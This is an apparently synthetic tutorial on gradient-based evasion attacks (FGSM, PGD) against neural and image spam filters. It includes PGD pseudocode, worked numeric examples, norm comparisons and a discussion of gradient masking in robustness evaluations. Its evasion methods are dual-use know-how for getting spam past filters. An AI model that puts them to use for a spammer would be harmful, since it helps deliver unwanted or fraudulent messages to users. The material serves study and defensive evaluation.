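# Gradient-based attacks on text classifiers: the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent applied to spam filters

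## How a neural spam filter reads a message and what an evasion attack changes

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming messages into spam, the unwanted ones, and ham, the legitimate ones. For most modern filters, developers train a classifier on messages that people have already labelled, and the classifier then gives each new message a score. Spammers earn money when their messages get through, so they have a reason to fool the filter. Vakanski (2024), in *AML in Cybersecurity*, a set of university lecture slides on adversarial machine learning, counts spam classifiers among the first uses of machine learning in security and among the first targets of attacks.

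An evasion attack changes an input at test time to make a trained classifier err. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces such attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently began to compute the changes from the model's own gradients, and much of the work that followed dealt with images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) come from that line of work. Both make small changes to numbers, so they suit images, which are already numerical. Because a spam message consists of characters, an attacker has to apply FGSM or PGD inside the neural filter, after the text has been converted to numbers. What the attacker gains depends on how the filter processes the text to reach a verdict.

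### From characters to a verdict

One spam message in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SMS Spam Collection* (2012) contains the words "claim your reward of 3 hours talk time". In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) built an email filter that would process those words in the same steps it uses for an email.

Their code first cleans the message by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation, numbers, hyperlinks and very common words, and reducing the remaining words to a base form. The fragment becomes something like "claim reward hour talk time". Each of these five words is a token, the unit that the classifier works on (other filters split words into smaller pieces). The cleaning already limits an attacker because it removes extra exclamation marks and digits before the text reaches the network.

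Next the filter replaces each token with an integer, its index in the vocabulary, and pads the list to a fixed length of 350. An embedding layer, which is a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry, then replaces each integer with a vector of 50 numbers, the token's embedding. Training sets the values in the table, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The message is now a 350-by-50 grid of 17,500 numbers, of which 250 represent its five words. Larger models use longer vectors; Vakanski gives 256 to 1,024 numbers per word as typical.

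The grid goes into the network proper, in this case a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which works through the sequence one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It condenses the message to 32 numbers, and a last layer combines those into one. In a two-class filter of this type the raw final score is usually a logit, z, which the logistic function converts into a probability of spam:

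p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the fragment gets z = 2.2. Then p is about 0.90, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 (z = 0) marks it as spam. Real services set their own thresholds. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial services at the thresholds their vendors recommend. Spam Hunter's was a score above 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, and OOPSpam's was a score above 3 on a scale of 0 to 6. An attack's success depends on the threshold as much as on the score. Lowering p from 0.90 to 0.55 would evade a filter with a threshold of 0.6 but not one with a threshold of 0.5.

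### Filters that count words

Older filters, and many in the research literature, have no embedding layer. They represent a message as a "bag of words", a count of each word that ignores word order. In Vakanski's example, "cheap" has a weight of 1.0 and "mortgage" has a weight of 1.5, so a message with both scores 2.5, above the spam threshold of 1.0.

Raw counts give too much prominence to words like "the", so many filters use TF-IDF weights instead (term frequency times inverse document frequency). For a given word in a given message:

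TF-IDF = (occurrences of the word ÷ words in the message) × log(messages in the training set ÷ training messages that contain the word)

Take a 20-word message and a training set of 100. If "the" occurs four times in the message and appears in all 100 training messages, its weight is 0.2 × log 1, which is zero. If "adventure" occurs once and appears in only two training messages, its weight is 0.05 × log 50, or about 0.20 with natural logarithms. (The counts are Vakanski's; the worked figures on the slides omit the logarithm and so come out higher.)

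For an attacker, the important difference between a TF-IDF vector and an embedding is what each coordinate represents. Each TF-IDF coordinate corresponds to a particular word, so if an attack raises the coordinate for "meeting", the spammer can roughly reproduce the change by using "meeting" more often. Spammers have long applied this principle by padding messages with innocent words. An embedding coordinate doesn't correspond to a particular word, so although an attack can easily raise one by 0.03, the spammer can't tell from that change what to type.

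### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD are white-box methods, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be a score or only whether the message landed in the spam folder. Few spammers have white-box access to a commercial mail filter, and NIST notes that white-box analysis rests on very strong assumptions; its main purpose is to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. An attacker without such access can train a substitute model, run the white-box attack on it, and send the resulting messages to the real filter. NIST mentions researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection with the help of such a substitute, also called a shadow model.

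White-box attacks start from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example whose true label is known. For a spam message the usual choice is L = −log p. At p = 0.90 the loss is about 0.11, and at p = 0.30 it is about 1.20. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that the attacker might change, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Developers use gradients too: in training they compute the slopes for the weights and adjust the weights to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the slopes for the embeddings, and moves the embeddings so that the loss goes up. For a small change δ and gradient g,

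L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

where x is the grid of embeddings and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. On a spam message a higher loss always means a lower logit, so for the fragment above the attack has one job, to get z from 2.2 to below zero.

An evasion attack also helps a spammer only when it makes spam pass as ham, since the spammer gains nothing when someone's ham goes to the spam folder. A saboteur might want the second outcome, but Vakanski's examples of this are mostly poisoning attacks, which differ from evasion because they corrupt what the filter learns, for instance by sending it spam stuffed with ordinary words so that it learns to associate those words with spam. The direction of the error is easy to overlook when a method comes from image research, where an untargeted attack counts any wrong label as a success. Hotoğlu and colleagues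 test both directions, inserting ham sentences into spam emails and spam sentences into ham emails. The second test is informative about the model, but a success rate that pools the two overstates or understates what a spammer could do, depending on which class is easier to get misclassified.

### Why text resists small changes

An image attack can brighten a pixel by one step out of 255 and still produce an image, but text has no such small step between "reward" and another word. The smallest change to text is one character, and in a filter that looks up whole words, changing one character produces a different token, often one missing from the vocabulary.

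A one-hot vector, the simplest way to write a word as numbers, is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Any two different words differ by 1 in two coordinates, so the straight-line distance between them is always √2, and no word can be changed into another by a smaller step. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, gave this as their reason for perturbing embeddings instead, since an embedding can be changed by any amount, however small.

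An embedding-space attack, which changes the vectors directly, still has to be turned back into text. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens occupies 20,000 points in the embedding space, and the lookup table can return only those points. The attack will almost always stop somewhere between them, where no text would produce the changed vectors. Miyato and colleagues, who introduced the technique to text, observed that a perturbed embedding maps to no word and that an adversary presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They therefore proposed adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly, only as a way to make a text classifier more accurate and stable, not as a defence.

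Later work also had difficulty turning perturbed vectors back into text. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) treats the lack of an obvious way to do this as the method's main drawback, and *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) adds that it makes the adversary's changes hard to interpret. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, attack the embeddings and then convert the result to text. The conversion undoes the attack if the closest word to each altered vector is the original word, because the output is then the original spam message with its original score.

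Embedding-space attacks are still useful as a test. If no change within some distance of a message could flip the verdict, then no real text within that distance could flip it either, which would be a strong guarantee. But a successful attack on the vectors doesn't show that a spammer could write the corresponding message. Even an attack that uses real text may fail, because phones and networks can alter the text they carry. Salman and colleagues kept only edits they had confirmed would survive delivery as a text message.

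### Success rate, recall and accuracy

Suppose a test set holds 100 spam messages and the filter, left alone, catches 95. The attacker alters those 95, and 38 of them now pass as ham. The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify, so here it is 38 ÷ 95, or 40%. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter catches. It was 95% before the attack and is 57% under it, because 57 of the 100 messages still go to the spam folder. The two measures are linked:

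recall under attack = recall before the attack × (1 − attack success rate)

Of the 43 spam messages the filter misses under attack, it would have missed five anyway, so the attack succeeded on 38 of the 95 messages the filter had caught, or 40%, rather than 43%. The difference is larger for a poor filter. One that catches only 60 of the 100 spam messages before the attack, and loses 5% of those to the attacker, also ends with a recall of 57%. The two filters look equally robust if we compare only recall under attack, but the attack succeeded eight times as often against the first.

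Accuracy under attack, the share of all messages that the filter still labels correctly, can understate an attack's effect because it includes ham, which the spammer doesn't alter. The SMS Spam Collection has 747 spam messages and 4,827 ham. If a filter labels 98% of the ham correctly and its results on spam match those in the first example, accuracy falls only from 97.6% to 92.5%, even though two in five of the spam messages it used to catch now get through.

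### The public corpora and the rest of the mail system

Most of the experiments on spam use one of a few public collections. None is recent.

| Corpus | Date | Spam | Ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 2002 onward | 1,897 | 4,150 |
| Enron-Spam | 2006 | 17,171 | 16,545 |
| TREC 2007 | April to July 2007 | 50,199 | 25,220 |
| SMS Spam Collection | donated 2012 | 747 | 4,827 |

The oldest of the four datasets comes from SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter whose developers published messages for testing. Enron-Spam, introduced in *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, combines legitimate mail (ham) from the mailboxes of Enron employees with spam from other sources. The *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) contains every message that reached one server over three months. The SMS collection draws its spam largely from a British complaints forum and much of its ham from students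 in Singapore. One of its sample spam messages announces a prize dated 2003.

Researchers report different message counts for these corpora, so two results on the same corpus may not rest on the same messages. Vakanski lists 20,170 spam messages in Enron-Spam, and Hotoğlu and colleagues use 9,354 SpamAssassin messages, although the corpus's own description gives 6,047. The age of the messages is a bigger concern. SpamAssassin's *Corpus Policy*, which governs the mail the project uses to tune its scores, advises against spam more than six months old because spammers' techniques change. Every collection in the table is far older than that.

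Deployed mail systems also weigh evidence outside the text. They check the sender against blocklists and consult authentication records: SPF, which lists the servers allowed to send for a domain; DKIM, a cryptographic signature; and DMARC, the domain's policy for mail that fails those checks. An old SpamAssassin rule list scores both kinds of evidence, adding points for a message body full of words used only once and for a sender that a blocklist has confirmed as a spam source. Mobile operators run comparable checks on routing data and sending volume. FGSM and PGD on embeddings change none of this evidence, and a spammer who gets the text past the classifier is still sending from the same server. Salman and colleagues wanted to measure how well filters judge content alone, so they registered a new SIM card to remove the effect of the sender's history.

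## The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, from pixels to word vectors

FGSM and PGD are methods for finding a change δ that raises a classifier's loss as much as possible within a budget. Both use the linear approximation from the previous section, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ. L(x) is fixed, so the attacker chooses δ to make g · δ large.

Suppose the budget limits the L-infinity norm, so that no coordinate may move by more than ε. Each coordinate can then use its full allowance whatever the others do. The attacker gets the most out of it by moving it the whole distance ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative:

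δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this rule and named it the fast gradient sign method. With slopes of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02 and a budget of 0.03, the change is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and under the approximation, the loss should rise by 0.03 × 0.52, or about 0.016. The coordinate with a slope of 0.02 moves as far as the one with a slope of 0.4. The method is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

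Under an L2 budget, the best single step is ρ · g / ‖g‖₂, which changes each coordinate in proportion to its slope. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the Fast Gradient L2 method.

### Many small changes that add up

Changing one coordinate by 0.03 hardly affects a classifier's score, but the input may have thousands of coordinates, and these small effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, FGSM shifts the score by ε × m × n. That shift grows with n, while the L-infinity norm of the change to the input stays at ε.

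The message fragment from the previous section has five words, which fill 250 numbers, and a logit of 2.2. Suppose the logit has a slope of either 0.1 or −0.1 in each number. FGSM with ε = 0.09 then lowers the logit by 0.09 × 0.1 × 250 = 2.25, just enough for the filter to classify the message as ham. If the attacker instead moved each number up or down by 0.09 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the logit would typically shift by only about 0.14. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

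For logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum, FGSM finds the worst change in the permitted region exactly. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The neural network with the 89.4% error rate did nearly as badly at the same ε, even though its score isn't a weighted sum, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. They included the LSTM, the type of network in the email filter that Hotoğlu and colleagues built, among the designs they described as deliberately close to linear.

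Later measurements count against this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how image classifiers behave along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The two ends of the line lay in different regions, and the network's slope changed more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The explanation predicts that both ends would lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. FGSM can still succeed if the signs of the slopes stay mostly right over the length of the step. Otherwise, a single step can miss a change that would have worked.

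### Why several steps beat one on a curved loss

Let a and b be the changes to two embedding coordinates, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, and suppose the filter's logit is

z = 1 − a − 0.3b + 0.9ab

The attacker wants z below zero. At the start, with a = b = 0, raising either coordinate lowers z, so FGSM moves both to 1. Under the linear approximation, z would then be 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.3, which is below zero. But the approximation ignores the last term, which adds 0.9, so the true value is 0.6 and the filter still classifies the message as spam.

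If the attacker moves in steps of 0.25 and recomputes the slopes each time, the first two steps lead to (0.5, 0.5). There, a is large enough that the slope for b has changed sign and raising b now raises z. The attack therefore starts lowering b and moves through (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 0) to (1, −0.25), where z is −0.15 and the message passes as ham. Three more steps reach (1, −1), where z is −0.6, the lowest value in the permitted region.

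This is PGD without its random start. The standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and take a small step of size α, along sign(g) for an L-infinity budget or along g / ‖g‖₂ for an L2 budget.
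3. If the step has left the permitted region, move to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. Optionally, restart from other random points and keep the change with the highest loss.

("Descent" is a confusing word for a method that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative of the loss.)

The projection depends on the norm. For L-infinity, clip every coordinate separately:

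δᵢ ← max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

For L2, shrink the whole change if it is too long:

δ ← δ · min(1, ρ / ‖δ‖₂)

If δ = (0.05, −0.02, 0.01) and ε = 0.03, clipping gives (0.03, −0.02, 0.01), which changes only the first coordinate. The L2 length of δ is about 0.055, so projection with ρ = 0.03 multiplies every coordinate by about 0.55 and gives roughly (0.027, −0.011, 0.005).

Papers define PGD differently. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, describe a version that starts from a zero perturbation and steps along the raw gradient instead of its sign. Raw-gradient steps shrink when the gradient does, so two PGD attacks with the same budget and α can move the input very different distances. A PGD result is hard to interpret without knowing how the attack starts, its step rule, its step size and the number of steps.

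PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, because a curved loss can have many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture depends on running PGD well. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) ran a version of PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. At every step size, the loss tended to level off too low, and a variant that adapts its step size reached a higher loss.

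### FGSM and PGD on one image classifier

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran both attacks on the same network at the same budgets. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units on the 60,000 MNIST training images for two passes. The trained network labelled 98.63% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Their PGD used a random start and 20 steps of 0.01, and both attacks kept every pixel between 0 and 1.

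| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

At ε = 0.02 the attacks are almost equal. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same on their own networks and attributed it to the loss being close to linear over such a short distance. The gap is widest at 0.15, where PGD's success rate is about 67% and FGSM's about 39% (assuming that images the network got wrong before the attack stay wrong). By 0.30, PGD's success rate can hardly rise further because almost no correct answers remain. A comparison at only one budget could therefore make PGD look barely better or much better than FGSM, depending on the budget.

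The PGD figures at the larger budgets probably understate what PGD can do. Twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20, but at ε = 0.30 the permitted range for a change is 0.60 wide. From a random starting point, a pixel can reach the edge the attack pushes it toward only if it starts in the third of the range nearest that edge. PGD still did more damage than FGSM, which moves every pixel the full 0.30 wherever the limits of 0 and 1 allow. The random start made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which ranged from 32.36% to 32.54% across five starts at ε = 0.15.

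Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, rounding each pixel to one of 16 levels before classification, which raised accuracy on the PGD images at ε = 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they had computed those images against the network without rounding. An attacker who knew about the rounding could adapt to it, so the 14-point gain is best read as an upper limit. They ran gradient attacks only on the digits. In the other half of the study, they tested an SMS spam filter with fixed edits to the text.

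### A spam filter that reads pixels

Pixel attacks apply unchanged to spam filters that classify images. In the 2000s spammers began to put their text inside pictures, where text filters couldn't read it, and developers responded with classifiers that analyze the picture itself. An attacker can send the altered picture to such a filter as an ordinary attachment. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, Phung and Stamp (2021) trained a multi-layer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) and a convolutional network on each of two collections, of 1,758 and 1,594 images, and tested the four resulting classifiers.

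Phung and Stamp assumed that a spammer wouldn't have access to the filter, so they trained four larger stand-in models that accept 400 by 400 pixel pictures. They computed the changes on those models, then shrank the altered pictures to the size the real filters read. Under FGSM with a magnitude of 0.1, the convolutional networks were 36.2% accurate on one collection and 82.8% on the other, and the perceptrons were 95.2% and 69.7% accurate. Phung and Stamp say only that the filters' accuracy before the attack was within roughly 7% of earlier published figures, so these numbers aren't enough to calculate the attack's success rates.

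The convolutional network that kept 82.8% accuracy would look fairly robust if tested with FGSM alone. A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern added to every picture, reduced the same network's accuracy to 8.4%. Phung and Stamp knew of no spammer who used such methods at the time, and they didn't run PGD. Their results are a historical example of gradient attacks on spam that produce images a spammer could send.

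### What changes when the input is a word vector

In an ordinary text filter, the attack works on the grid of embeddings. The formulas stay the same, but several assumptions that hold for images don't hold for text. Raina and Gales point out that limiting changes to the vectors doesn't ensure that a change to the words will go unnoticed.

**Range and scale.** A pixel has a lowest and a highest value, so an image attack clips twice, once to the budget and once to the valid range. An embedding coordinate has no fixed range, so an attack on embeddings clips only to the budget. It is also harder to tell how large a given ε is. On pixels from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is 3% of the scale for any classifier. But if a researcher multiplied every embedding in a filter by 10 and divided the weights of the next layer by 10, the filter would give every message the same score as before, while an attack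 with ε = 0.03 would have a tenth of its former effect. Embedding budgets are therefore comparable across filters only if the researcher also gives a reference scale, such as the typical spread of the coordinates or the distance from a word to its nearest neighbour.

This can also distort adversarial training. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed a network's hidden layers during training, activations with no upper limit grew very large, which made the perturbations relatively small. Embeddings have no upper limit either, so a filter trained against embedding perturbations of a fixed size ε could seem more robust only because its embeddings grew.

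**Padding and markers.** In the email filter from the previous section, 345 of the fragment's 350 positions are padding. An attack that is free to change them can alter 17,500 numbers instead of 250. If the filter responds to padding about as strongly as it does to words, then by the ε × m × n rule the attack needs only one seventieth of the budget. The filter would look alarmingly easy to fool, but only because the attack changed blank space. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, also add special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a message. The sender can't control these tokens, and many classifiers base their decision on the network's output at the first one. The attack should hold padding and markers fixed and change only the tokens that come from the sender.

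A BERT-type transformer looks up a token's embedding e, adds a vector p that encodes the token's position (and usually another for the segment of text), then normalises the sum. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned weights. Adding the change δ before or after the position vector gives the same result, because (e + δ) + p equals (e + p) + δ.

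Normalisation does change the size of a perturbation. If a token's coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.05, a change of 0.01 before normalisation becomes a change of about 0.2 after it, ignoring the learned weights. Normalisation also subtracts the mean, so adding the same amount to all of a token's coordinates can affect the classifier only if it is done afterwards. If an attack will later look for real words near the altered vectors, the natural place to make the change is before both steps, where the vectors still correspond to rows of the lookup table.

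The following pseudocode applies PGD to one spam message at that point. The filter runs as in normal use, with dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) turned off.

```
inputs: message, filter, norm, budget (ε or ρ),
        step size α, steps K, restarts R, spam threshold

E = embeddings of the message's tokens, before position
    vectors and normalisation
M = 1 at tokens the sender wrote, 0 at padding and markers

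repeat R times:
    δ = M × (random change within the budget)
    repeat K times:
        g = M × gradient of −log p(spam) at E + δ
        if norm is L-infinity:
            δ = δ + α × sign(g)
            δ = clip every entry of δ to [−ε, ε]
        if norm is L2:
            δ = δ + α × g / length(g)
            δ = δ × min(1, ρ / length(δ))
        if p(spam) at E + δ is below the threshold:
            return "evaded", δ
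return "not evaded"
```

FGSM is the L-infinity branch with one restart, one step, α = ε and δ starting at zero. If the gradient is zero everywhere, the L2 branch divides by zero and the L-infinity branch leaves δ unchanged. Real code should report that case, because it often means something is wrong with the attack.

The loop runs only on spam messages that the filter catches when they are unmodified, and the success rate is the share of these messages for which the loop returns "evaded". A result of "not evaded" means only that this search found no version of the message that gets past the filter.

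### How to tell a robust filter from a failed attack

If PGD gets only 10% of spam past a filter, the filter may be robust, or the attack may have missed changes that would have worked. Researchers have confused the two so often that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a list of checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They wrote it for images, but most of the logic also applies to embeddings.

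One check is whether PGD succeeds at least as often as FGSM at the same budget. If it doesn't, PGD has probably got stuck or taken steps that are too small. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone, because its inventors designed it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to be a strong test. They recommend scoring each message separately and counting it as a failure of the filter if any of the attacks gets it through.

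Success should also rise with the budget, because every change that a small budget permits is still available under a larger one. FGSM can do worse with a larger budget, even on an ordinary filter, because it always jumps to the edge of the permitted region. In the two-coordinate example above, FGSM lowers z to 0.53 at a budget of 0.72, but at a budget of 1 it overshoots and ends at 0.6. PGD with enough steps shouldn't have this problem.

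An attack's success rate should reach 100% once its budget is large enough. In images, an attacker who may move every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier can label. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to question a published accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. Embeddings have no uniform grey, but a ham message can serve the same purpose. If the filter correctly labels a ham message with as many tokens as the spam message, the attacker can evade the filter by replacing the spam's vectors with the ham's. This is possible once ε reaches the largest difference between the two messages in any coordinate, so an attack that still fails at that budget is weak.

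Finally, running the attack for more iterations or with more restarts should make little difference to the result. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate changes. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Each figure is correct for its own settings, but only the lowest is much use for estimating worst-case accuracy.

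### Gradient masking

When an attack fails these checks, a common cause is gradient masking, where the classifier has no useful gradients for the attack to follow, although changes that would fool it still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Besides failures of the checks above, the warning signs they listed include black-box attacks that beat white-box ones and random sampling that finds successful changes where gradient attacks find none.

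Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes a defence that clearly showed these signs. In the results for Sabre, published at a major security conference, 100 iterations of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM. On one speech dataset, the classifier was more accurate under PGD than without any attack. The evaluation code had replaced the true gradient of a preprocessing step with a crude estimate. Carlini changed one line to restore the true gradient, and accuracy under attack on MNIST fell below 5%, then to 0% when he increased the iterations from 7 to 100. A later version of the defence rounded its inputs to eight levels. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to reach 90% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Carlini removed the rounding while computing the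 attack and restored it for the test, and accuracy fell to 0%. A text filter that replaced each incoming vector with the nearest one in its vocabulary would block embedding-space gradients in the same way.

Text classifiers can also mask gradients without any such component. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that badly miscalibrated models, whose confidence doesn't match how often they are right, disrupt the search for attacks and so appear robust. The spam filter's arithmetic suggests one way this could happen. The slope of the loss −log p with respect to the logit z has size 1 − p, which is about 0.1 at z = 2.2 and about 0.000000002 at z = 20. Single-precision arithmetic can round the smaller value to zero, which leaves PGD no gradient to follow. To avoid this, the attacker can divide the logit by a constant, the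 temperature, before computing p. At a temperature of 10, a logit of 20 becomes 2 and the slope is usable again, while the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. Raina and colleagues showed that adjusting the temperature this way removes the apparent robustness, and they urge researchers to include it in every robustness test on text.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of the warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied one that adds random noise inside an image classifier. In one of their tests, it raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. But each gradient came from a single draw of the noise, so it was a poor guide to the classifier's average behaviour. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws at every step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.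 Dropout accidentally left on in a spam filter would add similar noise, and a researcher could mistake its effect for robustness.

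## How L-infinity and L2 limits change the attack, in a two-word spam filter

An attack's success rate depends partly on whether the researcher limits the L-infinity norm of the change to ε or its L2 norm to ρ. An L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately, whereas under an L2 limit, moving one coordinate a long way leaves less room to move the others. The difference is easiest to see in a filter whose logit is a weighted sum of the embedding coordinates, because the best attack under each limit then has an exact formula.

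### The best attack on a weighted sum

Write the logit as z = g · x + b, where x holds the message's embeddings and g holds the weights. The weights are also the slopes of the logit, so the attacker lowers z by moving against g. (In the previous section g was the gradient of the loss, which for a spam message points the other way.)

Under an L-infinity limit, the best attack is FGSM. Coordinate i lowers the logit by ε × |gᵢ|, so the total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the L1 norm of g:

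largest reduction under L-infinity = ε · ‖g‖₁

Under an L2 limit, the reduction equals the length of the change, times the length of g, times the cosine of the angle between the change and −g. The cosine reaches 1 when the change points straight against g:

largest reduction under L2 = ρ · ‖g‖₂

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) uses the general rule behind both formulas. For small changes, the most damage an attack can do is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual. If the limit is on the L1 norm of the change, the dual norm is the largest slope in absolute value, and the best attack uses its whole budget on that one coordinate.

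In this example, a filter receives the message "prize today". The embedding of "prize" is (1, 0) and that of "today" is (0, −1), so x = (1, 0, 0, −1). With g = (2, −1, 0.2, 0.1) and b = −0.4, the logit is 2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.5, and the filter marks the message as spam. The L1 norm of g is 3.3 and its L2 norm is about 2.25.

| Attack | Change to "prize" | Change to "today" | Logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
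| None | none | none | 1.5 | spam |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.5 | (−0.5, +0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.15 | ham |
| L2, ρ = 0.5 | (−0.44, +0.22) | (−0.04, −0.02) | 0.38 | spam |
| L2, ρ = 1.0 | (−0.89, +0.44) | (−0.09, −0.04) | −0.75 | ham |

When both limits are 0.5, the L-infinity attack evades the filter and the L2 attack fails. But the L-infinity attack moves four coordinates by 0.5 each, so its change has an L2 length of √(4 × 0.25) = 1.0, twice the L2 attack's limit. With a limit of 1.0, the L2 attack lowers the logit by 2.25, while the L-infinity attack lowers it by 1.65.

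The attacks also distribute the change differently. The L-infinity attack moves both words' vectors by 0.71, although moving "today" contributes only 0.15 of the 1.65. The L2 attack with ρ = 1.0 moves "prize" by 0.995 and "today" by 0.10. None of the altered vectors belongs to a real word, so the evasion works only on vectors inside the filter.

FGSM and PGD give the same result on this filter because a weighted sum has the same slopes everywhere. Starting from zero with steps of 0.1, L-infinity PGD reaches the FGSM result after five steps and stays there, and L2 PGD ends at the same point as the one-step L2 attack. Any difference between the attacks therefore comes from the norm.

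*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* lists a "Fast Gradient L-infinity" method, which divides the gradient by its largest entry instead of taking signs, so only the coordinate with the largest gradient moves by the full ε. On "prize today" with ε = 0.5, this method lowers the logit by 1.26 to 0.24, so the message is still classified as spam. The perturbation has the same L-infinity norm as FGSM's but the same direction as the L2 attack's.

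### Why equal numbers are not equal budgets

The L2 length of a change to n coordinates is at least the size of its largest coordinate and at most √n times that size. An L-infinity limit of 0.5 therefore permits every change that an L2 limit of 0.5 permits, and an L2 limit of 0.5 × √n permits every change that the L-infinity limit does. If both attacks find the true worst case, the L-infinity attack is at least as strong when the two limits are equal, and the L2 attack is at least as strong when its limit ρ is √n times the L-infinity limit ε. This holds for any filter, linear or not, so a finding that one norm gives the stronger attack can result from the choice of limits alone.

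The gap between the two limits is large for real filters. A message of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, the embedding size of the standard BERT model, has 76,800 coordinates, and the square root of that is about 277. An L-infinity limit of ε = 0.01 therefore allows a total L2 length of 2.77, or 0.28 per token, while an L2 limit of ρ = 0.01 allows 277 times less. A paper can describe either setting as "a perturbation of 0.01". *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025), for example, uses 0.01 as an L2 length in training.

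The slopes determine how much of this gap reaches the logit. When both limits are set to the same number, an L-infinity attack lowers a linear logit ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ times as far as an L2 attack. This ratio is 1 if a single coordinate has all the slope and √n if all slopes are the same size. For slopes that follow a bell curve around zero, it is about 0.8√n, or 221 for the 100-token message. When both perturbations have the same L2 length, the L2 attack lowers the logit further, but only by a factor of about 1.25 for bell-curve slopes and 1.36 for "prize today".
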